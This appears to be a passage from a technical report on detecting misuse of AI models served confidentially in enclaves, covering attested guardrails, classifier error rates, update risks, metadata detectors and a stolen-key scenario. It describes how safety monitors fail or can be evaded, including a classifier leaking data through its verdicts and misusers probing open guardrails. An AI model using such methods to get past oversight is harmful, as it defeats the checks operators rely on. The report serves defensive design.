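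OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, which compares related exchanges, on 19 August. The text can stay on the customer's machines or on OpenAI's under a key the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. Customers can share the text if they want to appeal. However, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even under zero data retention.

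These designs work well against someone using a stolen key, because the hospital pays the thief's bill and so has good reason to act on an alert. They work badly when the customer is dishonest, because that customer holds the evidence and may be warned that someone has noticed the misuse. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores its flags, or how the software would connect the parts of an attack divided among several customers who each hold their own logs.

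Even when a customer holds the key, it has to reach a program that the provider wrote, and the customer needs attestation to know that this program releases only an alert. Anthropic's announcement mentions no enclave. OpenAI pairs its safety system with Private Inference, an enclave service it began testing with a few customers on 25 November, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports. Neither company's announcement gives an error rate for its monitoring.

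### A classifier that releases only a verdict

A classifier inside the enclave could read each prompt and answer, then release a short verdict such as "fraud, high severity". *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tests a related idea, which is meant to let users of an AI agent verify that its developer ran a safety check, or guardrail.

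A public wrapper program, which includes the guardrail, runs in an enclave and later loads the developer's private agent. For each response, the enclave signs an attestation containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the prompt and response. The user computes the same hash and checks the signature. In the team's simulated attacks, these checks exposed all 10 attempts to change the guardrail's code and all 100 changes each to the attestation and the response.

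Running in the enclave made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower, and each attestation took another 98 milliseconds. The enclave also needed a larger rented machine, which cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small one that would otherwise have been enough.

The experiment did not test privacy. The classifier, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service that received the text, and the researchers did not assume prompts were secret from the developer. A confidential service would have to run the classifier inside the enclave too.

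Accuracy is a larger problem. Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of its warnings were correct. About 23% of the test messages were unsafe, a share that follows from the published scores, and misuse on a business platform should be much rarer. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are unsafe. The classifier wrongly flagged 11% of safe messages in the test, so the operator would receive:

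- Correct warnings: 100 × 0.54 = 54
- False warnings: 99,900 × 0.11 = about 11,000

On an ordinary platform, reviewers could read the flagged prompts and dismiss the false warnings. Here the operator has only the verdicts, but it could count them for each account. An honest customer who sends 200 prompts would get about 22 warnings, while one who sends 200 unsafe prompts would get about 108. The enclave would need to store only two counts per account, which partly answers Gogia's objection that no system can detect behaviour over time without remembering something.

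Counting warnings works only if the classifier's errors are fairly random. A hospital whose notes describe assaults and overdoses might trigger false warnings all day and look like a persistent abuser. Better classifiers would help. In Anthropic's 2025 test of its own classifiers, they added far fewer false refusals, but the test covered a narrow range of weapons questions.

### Who may update the classifier

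Attackers keep finding new ways around classifiers, so the operator will want to update them often, and each update could also change what the verdict reveals. For example, an operator could ship a classifier that reports "fraud" whenever a prompt mentions a particular drug trial. The alert would look routine, but the operator would learn from it which customers were working on the trial.

Attestation can reveal that the classifier changed, provided the measurement covers its weights as well as the program that loads them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), on safety audits in which both sides have secrets to protect, proposes that each participant check every measurement itself and release data only if all the measurements match. The hospital could apply the same rule and refuse a classifier it had not approved. But if the hospital takes a month to approve each version, the classifier will be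 a month behind the attackers. If the hospital's software accepts any version in a public log, updates are fast, but the hospital finds out about a bad one only after the software has accepted it.

Publishing the classifier would let outsiders inspect it, but Jin and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer can keep testing an open guardrail until something gets through. A misuser could do the same. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (2025) suggests a compromise for secret code in general, in which a public AI model checks the code against the user's concerns during attestation. It calls the result a "soft guarantee" because the model might miss a well-hidden trick.

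The operator could also divide the software in two, much as Jin and colleagues separate the public wrapper from the private agent. A small public wrapper that rarely changes would control what leaves the enclave, while the secret classifier inside it could change every day. If the wrapper allows only eight categories and four severities, each verdict has 32 possible values and carries at most five bits. A malicious classifier could still encode data in its verdicts, sending up to 50,000 bits over 10,000 requests, enough for two 3,000-character patient notes. But it would have to produce thousands of meaningless alerts, and a customer who receives every alert would probably notice.

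### Rules for opening a conversation

Some cases may justify showing the text to a person. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company may escalate threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, and society-wide dangers such as a massive cyberattack. On an ordinary platform, users must trust the company to stay within that list. An enclave could enforce the list by running a program that decrypts a conversation for a reviewer only if the classifier reports a listed danger, two named people approve, and the program adds an entry to a public log.

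*Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, argues that enclaves and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access, and give users better evidence than a policy does. The talk lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems, and calls the subject "an open area of exploration".

Updates are difficult because stored conversations outlast the program that encrypted them. If only the old program can get the decryption key, the operator loses the records at the next update. If the old program can pass the key to a new one, the new program might have looser rules, perhaps because a court ordered the change. Users could see the new measurement and stop sending prompts, but that would not protect the conversations already stored.

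The rule also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Attestation can prove that the program opens only conversations classified as threats to life, but not that the classifications are correct. With Llama Guard 3's error rate, reviewers would open many innocent conversations.

### Detection from volume, timing and identity

An operator can also study metadata instead of prompts. *FuseFSS* recommends authenticated access, rate limits, and checks on the output at the point where the service reveals it. Authentication and rate limits do not require the prompt text, but output checks do not help if only the customer can decrypt the answer.

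In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) tested a detector on simulated customer sessions because no provider has published labelled records of real misuse. Publishing such records would embarrass the provider and show attackers which behaviour exposes them. The simulation included stolen keys, distillation and six other kinds of attack, and about 98% of the sessions were innocent. The detector examined patterns across a whole session, such as how regularly requests arrived, because a single request provides little evidence of misuse.

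Lee scored the detector from 0 to 1 by averaging the share of correct flags over every possible alarm threshold. The detector scored 0.993 against the true answers but only 0.313 against the incomplete and delayed labels that a real safety team would have. Much of the difference comes from misuse that the team never confirmed. Suppose a platform has 100 malicious sessions and the team has confirmed 30. A perfect detector flags all 100, but 70 of those flags count as mistakes, so only 30% of its flags appear correct. An operator that cannot read prompts would confirm even fewer cases, so it would have more trouble measuring how well its detector works.

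Lee's detector used both metadata and signs that depend on the text, including how often the model refused a request, so the 0.993 does not estimate what metadata alone can achieve. Lee also designed the simulation, and real attackers may behave less predictably than simulated ones.

The detector was much worse at identifying the kind of attack. A score that combines missed cases and false alarms, averaged across categories, reached only 0.489 after Lee tuned the thresholds. An operator needs to know the kind of attack to choose a response, since a stolen key requires warning its owner, while a distillation campaign requires investigating the account holder.

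### Recognising the type of workload

When customers run their own programs in an enclave, the operator may not know whether a machine is serving a model, training one or mining cryptocurrency. The operator can still measure electricity use and network traffic. In training, GPUs work almost continuously and exchange results at every step, while the load on a chat service rises and falls with user activity. Mining needs heavy computation but little communication. An unexpected change from one pattern to another could reveal a hijacked account.

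However, power use is an unreliable guide to what a GPU is being used for. Asad and Grunseid's benchmark showed that protection alone can leave a GPU idle for longer when the software is unmodified, so an operator that monitors power to detect misuse might think a customer's purpose had changed when only the settings had. NVIDIA's confidential mode also turns off the performance counters that would give more detail.

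Even an accurate result identifies only the type of computing. A thief's role-playing service and the hospital's note summaries are both model serving. To distinguish them from outside, the operator would have to infer more from the size and timing of encrypted messages. A careful enclave service pads its messages to try to prevent such inferences, so better privacy would make this kind of detection harder.

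### A stolen key on a confidential service

Suppose the thief from the earlier example makes 500,000 calls in eight hours with the hospital's key, but the model now runs in an enclave. The operator checks the key outside the enclave and passes the encrypted prompt in. The table shows what evidence remains.

| Signal | On the confidential service |
|---|---|
| Which key made each call, and when | Survives |
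| Calls refused for lack of permission | Survive |
| Number of calls | Survives |
| Model chosen | Survives if the operator routes requests by model |
| Network address | Survives unless a relay hides it |
| Token counts and the bill | Survive if the program in the enclave reports them |
| Size of prompts and answers | Survives roughly, and padding blurs it |
| Text of prompts and answers | Vanishes |
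| Content ratings and jailbreak attempts | Vanish unless a classifier in the enclave reports them |
| Wording shared with other accounts | Vanishes |
| Traces of a key-sharing program inside the request | Vanish |

The hospital's alert on call volume would still go off after about ten minutes, because it depends only on the number of calls. An alert on a new model or an unfamiliar address could also work, although a relay like those Apple and Meta use would hide the address.

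Confidentiality would hamper the investigation afterwards more. Permiso could read in its logs what the thief of its decoy key was doing, but on a confidential service the hospital would not know whether someone using its stolen key had written love stories or malware. The enclave could encrypt a copy of each prompt with the hospital's public key, creating a log that the hospital could read but the operator could not. The hospital would have to switch this on in advance and ensure that the stolen key could not be used to switch it off.

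A customer who misuses a model with their own key leaves much less evidence. The remaining signals can still reveal a large campaign, such as the distillation effort that Anthropic said it traced partly through shared addresses and payments. But someone who pays by card and asks three questions a week about growing a pathogen produces no unusual volume, timing or bill, so only a program that reads the questions could detect the misuse.
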